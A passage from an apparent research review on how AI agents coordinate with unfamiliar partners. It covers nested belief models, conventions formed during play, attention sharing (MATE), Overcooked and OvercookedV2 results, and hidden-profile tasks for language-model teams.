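They illustrate the need for such models with a game in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a prize behind the other. Listening for the tiger's growl costs 1 and indicates the correct door 85% of the time. The prize is worth 10, and meeting the tiger costs 100. Opening a door has a higher expected payoff than a single listen only if the player is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl isn't enough, but two from the same side raise the probability to 97%. In a version with a second player, either player may open a door, after which the game puts the tiger behind a random one. If the first player treats the second as noise, with each door having a 10% chance of opening at every turn, two growls raise the probability to only 95%. A player who could tell that the other was still too unsure to open a door could correctly keep the estimate at 97%.

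With no limit on nesting, Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi found that a program can only approach the optimal plan and never finish computing it. They therefore cut the reasoning off at a chosen level. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) calls these finite versions the computable counterparts of the general model. In the notation of *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023), a level-0 agent has only a belief about the physical state s and disregards the other agent. At level ℓ, agent i has a belief about

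(s, bⱼ,ℓ₋₁, θⱼ)

where bⱼ,ℓ₋₁ is agent j's belief one level down and θⱼ is anything else about j that affects its behaviour. In the kitchen, a level-1 agent asks whether its teammate has seen the recipe. A level-2 agent can also ask whether its teammate thinks that the agent has seen it.

Stopping early is practical, but the right level depends on the partner. An agent that expects simple behaviour will miss a deliberate hint, while one that expects hints will read them into ordinary moves, as people seem to have done with the Hanabi program Outer. Off-belief agents had a similar problem. Their scores with one bot rose at every level, but their scores with another fell after the second. An agent could keep several levels in its library and infer which one fits, but each addition requires more computation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the computation for interactive POMDPs already grows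 exponentially with the number of possible teammates, while ATPO's grows only in proportion to it.

ATPO, ODITS and PIP avoid most of this by predicting what a teammate will do without modelling what the teammate thinks of the agent. This worked in their tests partly because nearly all the partners followed fixed policies. A partner who is also learning is harder to predict. If Alice is learning how Bob reads the lights while he is learning how she uses them, both may notice the mismatch and switch codes in the same round, leaving them as badly matched as before.

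## The view that teammates should form a code during the task

When both teammates are still learning, neither has a settled habit for the other to discover, but they can create one together. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) cites experiments going back to 1986 in which strangers quickly established shared conventions, and notes that people don't rely on language alone to do it. Hu and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that people often introduce conventions mid-game, which off-belief learning doesn't capture.

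In some tasks, strangers have to form a code during the task. In the lever game, both players could pick the 0.9 lever because it was the odd one out. With five identical levers and no shared names for them, nothing stands out, and a choice made in advance will match a stranger's only one time in five. Over ten rounds, the players average 2 points out of 10. But if each player sees what the other chose, the levers they chose in the first round now differ from the rest. If one player then stays put while the other copies, they can fail only in the first round, so they average 10 − ⅘ = 9.2 points.

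Designers can choose a rule such as "copy your partner" before the task begins, and that rule is formally also a policy, but players have to choose the lever during the game.

The players also need different roles. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, had language models write programs for this game, with the levers numbered differently for each player. Programs by Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.18 when paired with other programs by the same model, but only 2.27 when one program played both sides. This is probably because two players with identical rules copy each other at the same time, so they keep swapping levers and never choose the same one.

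### The repeated cat-and-dog game

Suppose Alice and Bob play T rounds of the cat-and-dog game. A new animal appears each time, and Bob hears after each answer whether he was right. Alice picks a code at random and keeps it, and Bob learns from it. They could follow any of these plans:

- **Guess first.** Bob learns the code from the result of his first guess, as in the earlier example of 20 rounds. The first round averages 0 and the rest earn 10 each, for a total of 10(T − 1).
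- **Show the animal every round.** Each round earns 10 − 5 = 5, for a total of 5T.
- **Show it once.** In the first round, Alice removes the barrier and flashes a light at the same time. Bob sees the animal and the light together, so he learns the code while giving a correct answer. After that, Alice uses only the lights. The total is 5 + 10(T − 1) = 10T − 5.

| Rounds | Guess first | Show every round | Show once, with a flash |
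|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 15 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 | 25 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 | 95 |
| 20 | 190 | 100 | 195 |

Alice's best option without a code is to show every round. Showing once overtakes this from the second round, and guessing first from the third.

Showing once requires a small change to the rules, because Alice normally does only one thing per round and here she must both flash and remove the barrier. If she removed the barrier without flashing, Bob would see the animal but learn nothing about her code. The plan also has the advantage that Bob doesn't need to hear his score. If he guessed first without that feedback, he would never learn the code and would average 0 for the whole game.

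Larger codes take longer to teach. With ten animals and ten lights, Alice would have to remove the barrier and flash a light each time a new animal appeared, until Bob had seen nine of them and could work out the last. They would lose at most 9 × 5 = 45 points, however long the game went on. They would never do worse than if Alice removed the barrier every round, since she would remove it no more often.

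### Who keeps still and who learns

These totals depend on one player keeping the same code while the other learns it. Either player can be the learner. If Bob always read the lights the same way and Alice adjusted to him, they would also earn 10(T − 1).

If neither player learns, they average 0, just as strangers with random codes do in a single round. They do no better if both switch codes after every mistake, because a mismatched pair then stays mismatched. If each player instead tosses a coin after a mistake to decide whether to switch, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them does, which fixes the mismatch. They would then make one mistake on average in a long game, compared with half a mistake when only Bob learns. Each mistake turns a gain of 10 into a loss of 10, so their expected total would approach 10T − 20.

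A Bob trained by level-1 off-belief learning never learns the code. He interprets every earlier flash as if Alice had acted at random, so he would treat even a hundred left flashes that all went with cats as a coincidence. Hayler and colleagues point out that off-belief learning therefore keeps choosing the safe option in repeated games, where a code would earn more.

Agents trained to work with strangers usually practise with partners who each stick to one convention, so they tend to learn to follow. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin found in *ConventionPlay* (2026) that two agents who can both adapt may then deadlock, each waiting for the other to commit. Their method adds practice partners who can adapt to some conventions but not all. An agent trained this way tries a better convention first and gives way if its partner doesn't follow.

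In a matching game of 20 rounds, ConventionPlay's agent held out for 3 to 6 rounds against a partner committed to the worst convention, while most other methods gave in within 3. Across three games where some conventions were worth more than others, holding out raised the score by 10% to 50% with partners who could adapt and lowered it by up to 5% with partners who couldn't. The gain was largest in a manufacturing game prone to deadlock. Sriraman and colleagues mainly studied uncertainty about which convention a partner prefers, so their results are more relevant to who should lead than to how to share private information.

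### Language models in the repeated game

Hayler and colleagues tested language models on ten rounds of a game like Alice and Bob's, with coloured levers instead of animals and shapes instead of lights. Showing the answer every round earns 50. When the models chose each move themselves, two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8 and two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Both models are now outdated, but they could clearly use a code over several rounds. Strangers who guess first should average about 90, so the copies of Grok probably often started with the same code in mind.

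Complete programs that models wrote for the game did much worse with unfamiliar partners. They averaged 96.3 when one program played both sides, but 25.5 when paired with a program by a different model. The lower score is about half of what they would have earned by showing the answer every round.

In a harder version, Alice presses one of two buttons, and a random wiring that neither player knows decides which shape Bob sees. Alice never sees the shape and Bob never sees the button, so they cannot settle on a code in advance, even if they think alike. When each program played both sides, the average score fell to 73.4, but when programs played with other models' programs, it was 51.2, twice as high as in the easier game. The margins of error are wide (about 14 points for the easier game and 6 for the harder one), but the difference makes sense because a program that can't assume a code has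 to include some way of learning one. Gemini 3 Pro's programs scored 90.5 both when each played both sides and when they played with one another. A team gets exactly this total if Bob quits the first round for the fixed reward of 0.5 and the code works in the other nine.

Hayler and colleagues also gave the models a short written principle against relying on arbitrary conventions. In a single round of the cat-and-dog game, this substantially helped models that chose their own moves. Every pairing among four models, including Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.2, earned the safe 5, while the smaller GPT-5 mini averaged between 4.47 and 4.92. But in the ten-round game, the principle reduced the scores of both Grok and GPT-5.2 to exactly 50, half the available points, because the models also applied it to codes they could have tested and learned during the game.

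### MATE and joint attention

People often settle on a target by watching where the other person looks. Psychologists call it joint attention when two people focus on the same thing and both know it. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) introduces MATE (Mutual Attention for zero-shot TEaming), a training method based on this idea.

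Each agent in MATE sees the task as an image. Its neural network produces an attention map, a grid of weights that marks which parts of the image it is focusing on. The method works as follows:

1. Train with other-play, whose random relabelling keeps the agents from building a code on colours or positions.
2. At every step, give each agent its partner's attention map from the step before, translated into the agent's own labels. The agent uses this map along with its own image to choose an action and to direct its own attention.
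3. During training, use an object detector to find the objects that matter, such as cards or apples. Add up agent i's attention over the cells that each object e covers. This gives pᵢ,ₜ(e), the share of its attention on that object at step t.
4. Work out the target qⱼ,ₜ(e) from what partner j goes on to look at. An object that the partner is focusing on now has a weight of 1, and one that it next focuses on δ steps later has a weight of η^δ. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.
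5. Penalise each agent when its attention differs from the target:

L_MATE = −(1/2H) Σᵢ Σₜ Σₑ qⱼ,ₜ(e) log pᵢ,ₜ(e)

Here H is the number of steps in the game. The full training loss is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss plus λ × L_MATE, where λ sets the weight of the attention loss. With η = 0.9, the value used in the card game below, an object that the partner will next look at in three steps has a weight of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 before scaling. The loss therefore trains an agent to look where its partner is looking or will soon look. Because it counts only attention to objects, the agents gain nothing by both looking at an empty corner.

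Benintendi and colleagues designed the Card Alignment Game to isolate the problem. Two players score 1 if they pick the same card out of five and 0 if they don't. They spend seven steps pointing at cards before choosing privately. During training, each sees the cards in a different order and with different colours. Neither sees where the other is pointing, so they can exchange information only through the attention maps.

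They also tested MATE on two established games. In Level-Based Foraging, two agents have 50 steps to collect eight apples on a grid, and both must be at an apple to pick it up. In the OvercookedV2 kitchen, only one cook sees the recipe, and the other must infer it from the ingredients the first carries. The table compares MATE with ordinary self-play training.

| Game | Ordinary training, familiar partner | Ordinary training, stranger | MATE, familiar partner | MATE, stranger |
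|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card Alignment Game | About 1 | About 0.2 | 0.872 | 0.823 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 0.356 | 0.229 | 0.460 | 0.446 |
| OvercookedV2 | 167.6 | 104.2 | 143.3 | 132.2 |

Random choice would score 0.2 in the card game. Other-play alone stayed at that level even with familiar partners, and the high-entropy training that Forkel and colleagues used successfully in Hanabi never rose above it with strangers. Agents trained with these methods had no way to exchange information during the game, so the low scores are weaker evidence against the methods than they seem.

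Removing parts of MATE is a fairer test. Agents that shared attention but trained without the object loss also stayed at chance, so a channel alone wasn't enough. Agents that trained without other-play turned attention into another private code, so they matched every time with familiar partners but only at chance with strangers. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues, which rewards agents for looking at the same place, had the same result.

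In foraging, MATE's agents converged on the same apple, while other-play agents each focused on their own surroundings and often ran out of time. But both agents can see the whole grid, so this game and the card game test whether strangers can agree on a target. Only the OvercookedV2 kitchen involves private information about the task.

The evidence from that kitchen is weaker. MATE scored 132.2 with strangers, compared with 125.3 for high-entropy training (standard error 14.4) and 116.8 for other-play (standard error 10.9). An agent could see its partner's attention only within its own field of view, so that the map wouldn't reveal the recipe. The two views overlapped for 262 of the 400 steps, and then by only about 11 of 50 cells. A simpler change, centring each image on the agent, seems to have mattered more. OvercookedV2 had reported a score of 47 for other-play, and Benintendi and colleagues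 attribute most of their higher score to that change. They leave other kitchens to future work, including the ones designed to require a new code, which the next section discusses.

MATE also needs a lot of agreement beforehand. The agents must see each other's attention, which in practice means sending out part of their networks' internal workings in a common format. They also need an object detector during training. The strangers in these tests were all trained in separate runs of the same method. A camera can follow a person's gaze, but nobody has tested whether MATE's agents could read people's attention or whether people could read theirs.

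### When a question is worth asking

A new teammate can sometimes ask questions. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes a 2014 study by Barrett and colleagues on how to communicate with unknown teammates using a limited set of symbols. Their tasks were like slot machines, where each decision is a single choice of which arm to pull. *Expected Value of Communication for Planning in Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Macke, Mirsky and Stone, 2021) considers tasks that need a sequence of steps. In its example, a hospital robot fetches tools for a physician who is willing to answer an occasional question but doesn't want constant interruptions.

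The value of a question q is the cost that the team expects to save by hearing the answer:

V(q) = E[cost] − Σᵣ P(r) E[cost | r]

where r is a possible answer and P(r) is its probability. The agent should ask only if V(q) is greater than the cost of asking. For example, suppose a robot doesn't know which of two equally likely toolboxes it needs, and going to the wrong one would add six steps. Guessing adds three steps on average, so a question that takes one step is worth asking. If the physician's next move will reveal the answer anyway and both toolboxes lie in the same direction, the question is worth nothing yet.

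Macke and colleagues build this into their planner by requiring that the teammate's goal still be unclear and that the agent's best action depend on that goal. They estimate how long the goal will stay unclear by calculating how many steps the teammate will probably take before doing something that fits only one possible goal.

Tests of the planner used 100 random layouts of a 20 × 20 grid with 50 workstations and 5 toolboxes. The robot could ask whether the worker's goal was among any set of stations. When naming more stations carried no extra penalty, the planner did about as well as simpler rules for choosing questions. As the penalty for each station rose, the planner did much better than those rules, and it asked 23% fewer questions at the highest penalty than at zero. It needed several hours of preparation for each layout and about 9 seconds of computing per task, compared with less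 than a quarter of a second per task for the simpler rules.

The same rule applies to Alice and Bob. Suppose that before the first round, Bob could give up points to ask Alice what a left flash means. If he hears his score after each round, the answer improves only his first guess, so it is worth 10 points however long the game lasts. If he never hears his score and Alice uses only the lights, the answer is worth 10T points.

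A question can save a team from working out a code by trial and error, but Bob can ask this one only if he and Alice already share a language and a name for the left light. Macke and colleagues similarly assume that their robot and worker start with an agreed way of asking and answering, and that the worker always answers truthfully. Mirsky and colleagues treat teams that have to learn such a protocol during the task as a separate case.

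### Whether the early losses are worth it

A team that forms its code during the task performs worst at the start, and some tasks end before the code becomes useful. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), groups of language models had to agree on a name from a list. They did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point the test could detect. When each model saw the list in a different order, most groups took between 75 and 129 interactions.

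Early mistakes can also carry a large penalty. If Bob loses L points for a wrong answer instead of 10, guessing first beats showing the animal every round only when the number of rounds, T, is greater than 1 + L/10. With the usual penalty of 10 points, guessing first breaks even after two rounds. With a penalty of 100 points, it takes 11. If the first mistake kills a patient, no number of later rounds can make up for it.

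Defenders of the view can reply that a team loses points only once to establish its code and can then use it in every later round. If Alice shows the animal once with a flash, the team averages 10 − 5/T points per round over T rounds, which is 7.5 over two rounds and 9.75 over twenty. This plan also avoids wrong answers, so the objection about mistakes applies mainly to teams that have no safe way to demonstrate a code.

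Alice may still doubt that Bob can learn. Showing the animal once and then relying on the lights whatever happens is better than showing it every round only if he is more than 50% likely to learn. She can lower that threshold by watching the results and going back to showing the animal after his first mistake. If Bob ignores the lights and guesses, he will take two tries on average to make that mistake, and the team will score about 10 points less than if she had shown the animal every round. If he learns, the team gains 5(T − 1) points, or 95 over twenty rounds. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if he has about a 10% chance of learning, whereas in a single round Alice had to be more than 75% sure that he already shared her code.

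## Whether failures with strangers come from hidden information or from unfamiliar situations

A low score with strangers can come from unfamiliar situations as well as from teammates misreading each other's signals. An agent that has trained with a single partner has practised only in the situations that this partner creates. If a stranger leaves plates on a different counter, the agent may end up in a position it has never practised and play badly, even if it can see everything and needs no signals.

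The two problems call for different remedies. More varied practice should help an agent that fails in unfamiliar situations, but it wouldn't help Bob read the lights in a single round of the cat-and-dog game, because a left flash means "cat" from one Alice and "dog" from another.

In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue that a popular test of coordination had mostly been measuring how well agents handle unfamiliar states. They give three reasons why agents might score lower in cross-play than in self-play: some training runs may have produced weak agents, agents may play well only in states they know, or agents may have learned incompatible conventions. They consider only the last a true coordination problem.

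### The Button Game

Gessler and colleagues changed the cat-and-dog game so that strangers have nothing to agree on. Alice sees the animal and presses one of N buttons, numbered from 0. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. If she presses button a, bulb number 2a + x lights up. Bob sees the bulb and names the animal, for the same points as before. With three buttons, the bulbs work like this:

| Alice presses | Bulb for a cat | Bulb for a dog |
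|---|---|---|
| Button 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Button 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Button 2 | 4 | 5 |

An even number always means a cat and an odd number always means a dog. Alice couldn't mislead Bob if she tried.

Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately. Each pair did well together, but the agents failed with strangers. If a Bob's own Alice always presses button 0, he sees only bulbs 0 and 1 in training. When a stranger presses button 2, he faces a bulb he has never seen, and his answer is arbitrary because his network wasn't trained on it. The researchers then trained another Bob with an Alice who pressed buttons at random. He saw every bulb and scored perfectly with every Alice. This training would not have helped in the original cat-and-dog game, because Bob would have learned nothing from random flashes.

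### State augmentation in the original Overcooked

Overcooked is a cooperative game in which two cooks fill pots with onions, put the soup on plates and deliver it. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) counts over 700 papers that use Overcooked to study zero-shot coordination. Both cooks see the whole kitchen. The five standard layouts have only one recipe, so a cook can be unsure only about where its partner will go, as Yang and colleagues note.

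When Gessler and colleagues played with published Overcooked agents, small surprises were enough to stop them. If a person put plates on several counters, an agent might stand in a corner or keep picking up the same onion and putting it down. This suggested that the agents were lost rather than following a different convention. To test the idea, the researchers trained ten agents with a method they call state augmentation:

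1. Let every pair of agents play together, and save every tenth state of their games.
2. Train each agent only with a copy of itself, but start each game from a randomly chosen saved state.
3. Repeat both steps with the updated agents, for ten rounds in all.

The agents encounter the situations that strangers create but never learn from playing with a stranger, so they can't develop a convention with one. They get the same total amount of training as a second group that learns by ordinary self-play.

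| Layout | Ordinary, self-play | Ordinary, cross-play | Augmented, self-play | Augmented, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |

Strangers already played well together in two of the five layouts. In the other three, state augmentation greatly improved cross-play, and no pairing failed completely any more. Gessler and colleagues conclude that poor coverage of states causes most of the gap and that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination.

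That is convincing for Forced Coordination, where the gap shrank from 61 points to 8. It is less convincing for Counter Circuit, where the gap fell from 104 to 44, and for Coordination Ring, where it fell from 118 to 71. Some of the Coordination Ring agents had also found a faster strategy, so part of their improvement with strangers may come from cooking faster. The remaining gaps could come from conventions, such as which way to walk around the ring, or from states that the saved games still missed.

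State augmentation is also more useful for diagnosing these failures than for fixing them, because its states come from games between the same agents that later meet in the test. Firms that train their agents separately could not collect such states.

### Other evidence from fully visible games

Later work mostly supports the diagnosis. Zhang and colleagues trained agents with varied partners in many computer-generated kitchens, but kept the five standard layouts out of training. Across those five layouts, their agents had a higher average cross-play score than agents from earlier methods that had trained on each one. Their agents also scored highest when 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in two of the layouts. If clashing conventions were the main obstacle, it would be surprising for agents new to a kitchen to do better than agents trained in it.

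*PopGen* (2026) gives an example of a failure that comes from narrow experience. Ordinary self-play agents had learned to plate and serve soup. When a partner took over those jobs, the agents didn't switch to filling the pots and added no onions, even though they could see what the partner was doing.

Forkel and colleagues improved cross-play in Overcooked with a different method, the large bonus for unpredictable behaviour that worked well in Hanabi. Previous Overcooked studies they knew of had set the bonus at 0.1 or less, but scores with strangers sometimes kept rising as the bonus increased to 0.5. This doesn't settle why they fail with strangers, because a large bonus both makes agents visit more states during training and discourages arbitrary conventions.

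Conventions can clash even when nothing is hidden. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied four agents that must each reach a different one of four goals on a small grid. Every agent sees the whole grid. Agents trained by self-play scored 990 with familiar partners but 77 with strangers, because each team had its own habit about who goes where. Agents trained instead with partners that lost points for entering certain states, and so developed different habits, scored 957 with strangers.

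So practice can also fix some clashes between conventions. An agent that sees a teammate heading for the left-hand goal can learn to go elsewhere, whatever the teammate's habit is. A hidden recipe is harder to handle, because watching a stranger put an onion on the counter doesn't reveal what the stranger means by it.

### When partial observability matters

Restricting what agents can see doesn't by itself make a task harder to coordinate. The task also has to be unpredictable. Gessler and colleagues cite a result by Ellis and colleagues from 2023. If a task always starts the same way and every action always has the same effect, there is a best joint plan that uses only the time and each agent's identity. Two cooks could memorise their moves and carry them out blindfolded. (Strangers might still memorise different plans and bump into each other, but not because of anything hidden.)

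The cat-and-dog game shows how the value of hidden information depends on uncertainty. Suppose the animal is a cat with probability p, where p is at least ½. A Bob who sees nothing and always answers "cat" averages 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10. If he knew the animal, he would earn 10, so the information is worth

10 − (20p − 10) = 20(1 − p)

Removing the barrier gains 10 points when both animals are equally likely, 2 points when the probability of a cat, p, is 0.9, and nothing when the animal is always a cat. It also carries a 5-point penalty, so Alice should stop doing it once p is above 0.75.

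The agent must also be unable to deduce the hidden fact from what it sees. A cook who can't see the order doesn't need to be told it if the kitchen stocks only onions. Gessler and colleagues retrained agents on the five original layouts with random starting positions and a view of only two cells in each direction. These agents did as well as, or better than, earlier agents that could see everything.

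Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, tested how often these conditions hold in practice. They trained standard agents on 37 tasks from well-known benchmarks, which researchers treat as Dec-POMDPs. Agents with memory did significantly better than agents without it on only 16 tasks. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) likewise reports that agents without memory match or beat agents with it on some benchmarks, including Hanabi.

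Tessera and colleagues also estimated how much one agent's private history reveals about a teammate's next action, beyond what the teammate's own history reveals:

I(hᵢ; aⱼ | hⱼ)

Here hᵢ and hⱼ are the two agents' histories, aⱼ is the teammate's action, and I is mutual information, a standard measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The estimate was higher than chance in one of the five original Overcooked layouts and in 9 of the 11 layouts tested from OvercookedV2, the redesigned game. The designers would have hoped for this contrast, but the measure is rough. The exact value should be zero because each agent chooses its action from its own history alone, so positive results depend on how the program approximates the histories.

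### What OvercookedV2 adds

Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2 to meet both conditions. Each cook sees only the cells around it, up to two in each direction in the main tests. The game has several ingredients. It picks a recipe at random and can pick a new one after each correct delivery. A board shows the current recipe, but only cooks near it can see it. Starting positions can also be random.

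A correct dish earns 20 points and, in these tests, a wrong one loses 20. A cook who doesn't know the recipe and guesses between the two possible dishes therefore averages ½ × 20 + ½ × (−20) = 0 points. Without the penalty, the cook could alternate between the two dishes and still gain points.

The researchers designed three classes of layout, each with a simple and a more complex version. In every layout, only one cook can see the recipe.

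- **Grounded Coordination** extends the cat-and-dog game over time. The informed cook can signal by moving around or putting ingredients on a counter. It can also press a button that shows the recipe to its partner for a while, at a cost in points.
- **Test-Time Protocol Formation** has no such button, but the game tells the cooks when a delivery is correct. Strangers can use this feedback to work out a code as they play.
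- **Demo Cook** has neither a button nor feedback. The uninformed cook has to infer the recipe from what its partner does, especially from the ingredients it puts in the pot.

These correspond closely to relying on signals a stranger can read, forming a code during the task, and inferring what a teammate knows.

### Four training methods compared

Gessler and colleagues tested ordinary self-play, state augmentation, other-play (which here swapped the two recipe ingredients at random for each agent) and fictitious co-play. Strouse and colleagues introduced fictitious co-play in 2021 as a way to prepare an agent for people without using human data. It first trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of them at several stages, so that the population includes clumsy partners as well as skilled ones. It then freezes the copies and trains a new agent to do well with all of them. Gessler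 and colleagues used eight agents saved at three stages, which makes 24 partners. The new agent's policy π should maximise its average score with them:

(1/24) Σₖ J(π, πₖ)

where πₖ is the policy of partner k.

The table gives the average self-play score followed by the average cross-play score, for ten agents per method.

| Layout | Ordinary self-play | State augmentation | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
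|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 / −55 | 156 / −17 | 122 / 4 | 64 / 46 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 / −12 | 165 / −16 | 121 / −9 | 86 / 6 |
| Test-Time Simple | 145 / −81 | 161 / −55 | 121 / −3 | 35 / 6 |
| Test-Time Wide | 194 / −30 | 137 / −12 | 175 / −11 | 95 / 23 |
| Demo Cook Simple | 172 / 36 | 170 / 112 | 149 / 47 | 22 / 1 |
| Demo Cook Wide | about 180 / 40 | 192 / 60 | 162 / 62 | 45 / 13 |

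With strangers, ordinary agents scored below 0 in the first four layouts, which is worse than if they had delivered nothing. In Test-Time Simple, a score of −81 means about four more wrong deliveries than correct ones per game. Recordings show that familiar partners had learned to signal the recipe, for example by placing an ingredient on the middle counter, and that strangers misread such signals. The strangers then either kept delivering the wrong dish or stopped working.

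State augmentation helped a lot in the original game but left the average below zero in all four of these layouts. This is the main evidence that OvercookedV2 tests more than familiarity with the kitchen.

In Demo Cook Simple, by contrast, state augmentation raised the cross-play score from 36 to 112 and cut the gap from 138 to 54, so unfamiliar situations probably caused more than half of the failure even though the recipe was hidden. As in the Button Game, a partner can learn the hidden information without knowing any code, because a cook who knows the recipe and wants to follow it will put the right ingredient in the pot.

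Other-play scored within 11 points of zero with strangers in all four Grounded Coordination and Test-Time layouts. It seems to have stopped agents from acting on false signals, but not to have given them a better way to share the recipe. The button in the Grounded Coordination layouts offered a better way, but the agents evidently gained little from it.

Fictitious co-play was the only method with a positive average everywhere, but its best cross-play score was 46. Its self-play scores are low partly because self-play pairs the agent with a copy of itself, which it never trained with. Gessler and colleagues also suggest that 24 partners may have been too few.

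### How far the comparison can separate the two causes

The fairest comparison is between ordinary training and state augmentation, which used the same settings. Other-play trained for 50 million steps instead of 30 million, with twice the bonus for unpredictable behaviour, and fictitious co-play had four times the bonus. Forkel and colleagues have since shown that this bonus alone can greatly change cross-play scores, so the table doesn't reliably show which method is best.

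Even in the fairest comparison, if practice in new states closes a gap, unfamiliarity was probably the cause, but a gap that stays open doesn't rule unfamiliarity out, because the practice may have been incomplete. The OvercookedV2 agents start each game with an empty memory, so an agent that begins from a saved state has no record of how the game reached it. State augmentation therefore exposes agents to unfamiliar kitchen states, but not to the unfamiliar sequences of signals that a stranger would produce.

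The averages are also less certain than they look. In Grounded Coordination Simple, ordinary agents' cross-play scores averaged −55, with a standard deviation of 124. One would expect a spread that wide if some pairs happened to share a code and others had opposite codes. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores in Yokai also formed clusters, and they warn that a few weak training runs can distort the average when the total number of runs is small.

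Ten agents can form 90 pairings, counting each agent in each role, but Forkel and colleagues point out that these pairings aren't independent because they share members. If the pairings were independent, the standard error of the average would be 124/√90 ≈ 13. Using only five pairs with no shared members would give 124/√5 ≈ 55. The true uncertainty is probably between these figures, so the rise from −55 to −17 with state augmentation could be due to chance. The rise from 59 to 140 in the original Counter Circuit is much harder to attribute to chance.

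The way agents see the kitchen also matters. Benintendi and colleagues tested MATE in the Demo Cook Simple kitchen with each agent's view centred on itself. The original version had placed what the agent saw on a fixed map of the whole kitchen, which they found encouraged conventions tied to particular positions. With the new view, agents with ordinary training scored 104 with strangers, compared with 36 in the original study. Other training details also differed, so the scores are not strictly comparable. Still, 104 is close to the 112 that state augmentation had achieved, which makes it less likely that the hidden recipe was the main problem in this layout.

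Gessler and colleagues added memory so that agents could remember the recipe, but Tessera and colleagues found that it gave no significant advantage in any of the 11 OvercookedV2 layouts they tested. They tested agents with familiar partners, who can rely on a fixed code and may have little to remember. Strangers working out a code from feedback, however, have to remember which signals came before which deliveries. Ordinary training may therefore give agents little reason to develop the skill that the Test-Time layouts require.

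Gessler and colleagues expected off-belief learning to do well in the Grounded Coordination layouts, by using the button, and to struggle in the Test-Time layouts, but they didn't test this. They built an interface for human players but left games with people to future work. The 73 people in the study by Zhang and colleagues played the original Overcooked, where both cooks see everything, so we can't learn from their games how well an agent would work with a person who knows the recipe when the agent doesn't.

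## Whether free communication solves the problem

Alice and Bob would not need a code if they could talk. She would say "cat", he would answer "cat", and they would score 10 every time, because both already know English. Language models have the same advantage, since they all learn from human writing. Dafoe and colleagues took this optimistic view, writing that common interest and a means of communication easily overcome private information. Goldman and Zilberstein's mathematics seems to support it, because planning for a team with free and instant sharing is no harder than planning for a single agent.

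Alice has an easy job, though, because she knows one relevant fact and knows that Bob lacks it. A nurse or an engineer may know dozens of facts without knowing which matter to a decision or which their colleagues have already seen. A shared language lets them pass on any fact, but they still have to choose what to mention.

### Hidden profiles in human groups

Psychologists have studied that choice since 1985, when Stasser and Titus introduced a group task now known as a hidden profile. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues explain in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles* that each member starts with facts that support an inferior option. Everyone knows some of the facts, while others are known to only one member. Pooling what the members know reveals the right answer.

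Suppose a committee of three has to choose between two job candidates. Everyone knows the first candidate's four strengths. The second candidate has six, but each member knows only two of them, and no two members know the same ones. Each member therefore compares four strengths with two and prefers the first candidate. Without a discussion, they would all vote for the wrong person.

Discussion helps less than one might expect, partly because a fact that only one member knows is less likely to come up than a fact that everyone knows. Suppose each of four members mentions any fact they know with probability 0.3, independently of the others. A fact that all four know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.76, and a fact that only one knows with probability 0.3. If the right answer depends on four facts, each known to only one member, the probability that all four come up is 0.3⁴, which is less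 than 1%. Even if members mention each fact they know 80% of the time, all four come up in only 41% of discussions.

In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies from 25 years of this research. Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report that groups in these studies spent much more of the discussion on facts everyone knew than on facts only one member knew, and found the right answer less often than groups whose members all had every fact. Faulmüller and colleagues examine a further cause, the individual preference effect. People tend to stay with the option they favoured at the start, so a group can fail even after its members have shared all the facts.

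### HiddenBench

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) used this research to build HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for teams of language models. They wrote three tasks, adapted five from earlier studies of people, and had GPT-4.1 generate the other 57.

In one task, four village leaders have to choose where to evacuate during a break in heavy rain. The options are West City, East Town and North Hill.

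| Who knows it | Fact |
|---|---|
| Everyone | West City lies across a bridge, and its hotels have supplies |
| Everyone | East Town lies through a tunnel and offers shelter and volunteers |
| Everyone | North Hill has a driveway and walking trails, and a school with little privacy |
| Everyone | A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill |
| Leader 1 | The river is just below the bridge |
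| Leader 2 | A dam upstream is about to release water |
| Leader 3 | A supply truck was heading for the tunnel |
| Leader 4 | A massive fire has blocked the truck |

North Hill is the only choice the villagers can reach, although it looks like the worst one. The water from the dam will cover the bridge, and the truck is blocking the tunnel. No single private fact is enough to establish this. Leader 1, for instance, could take the river level as good news.

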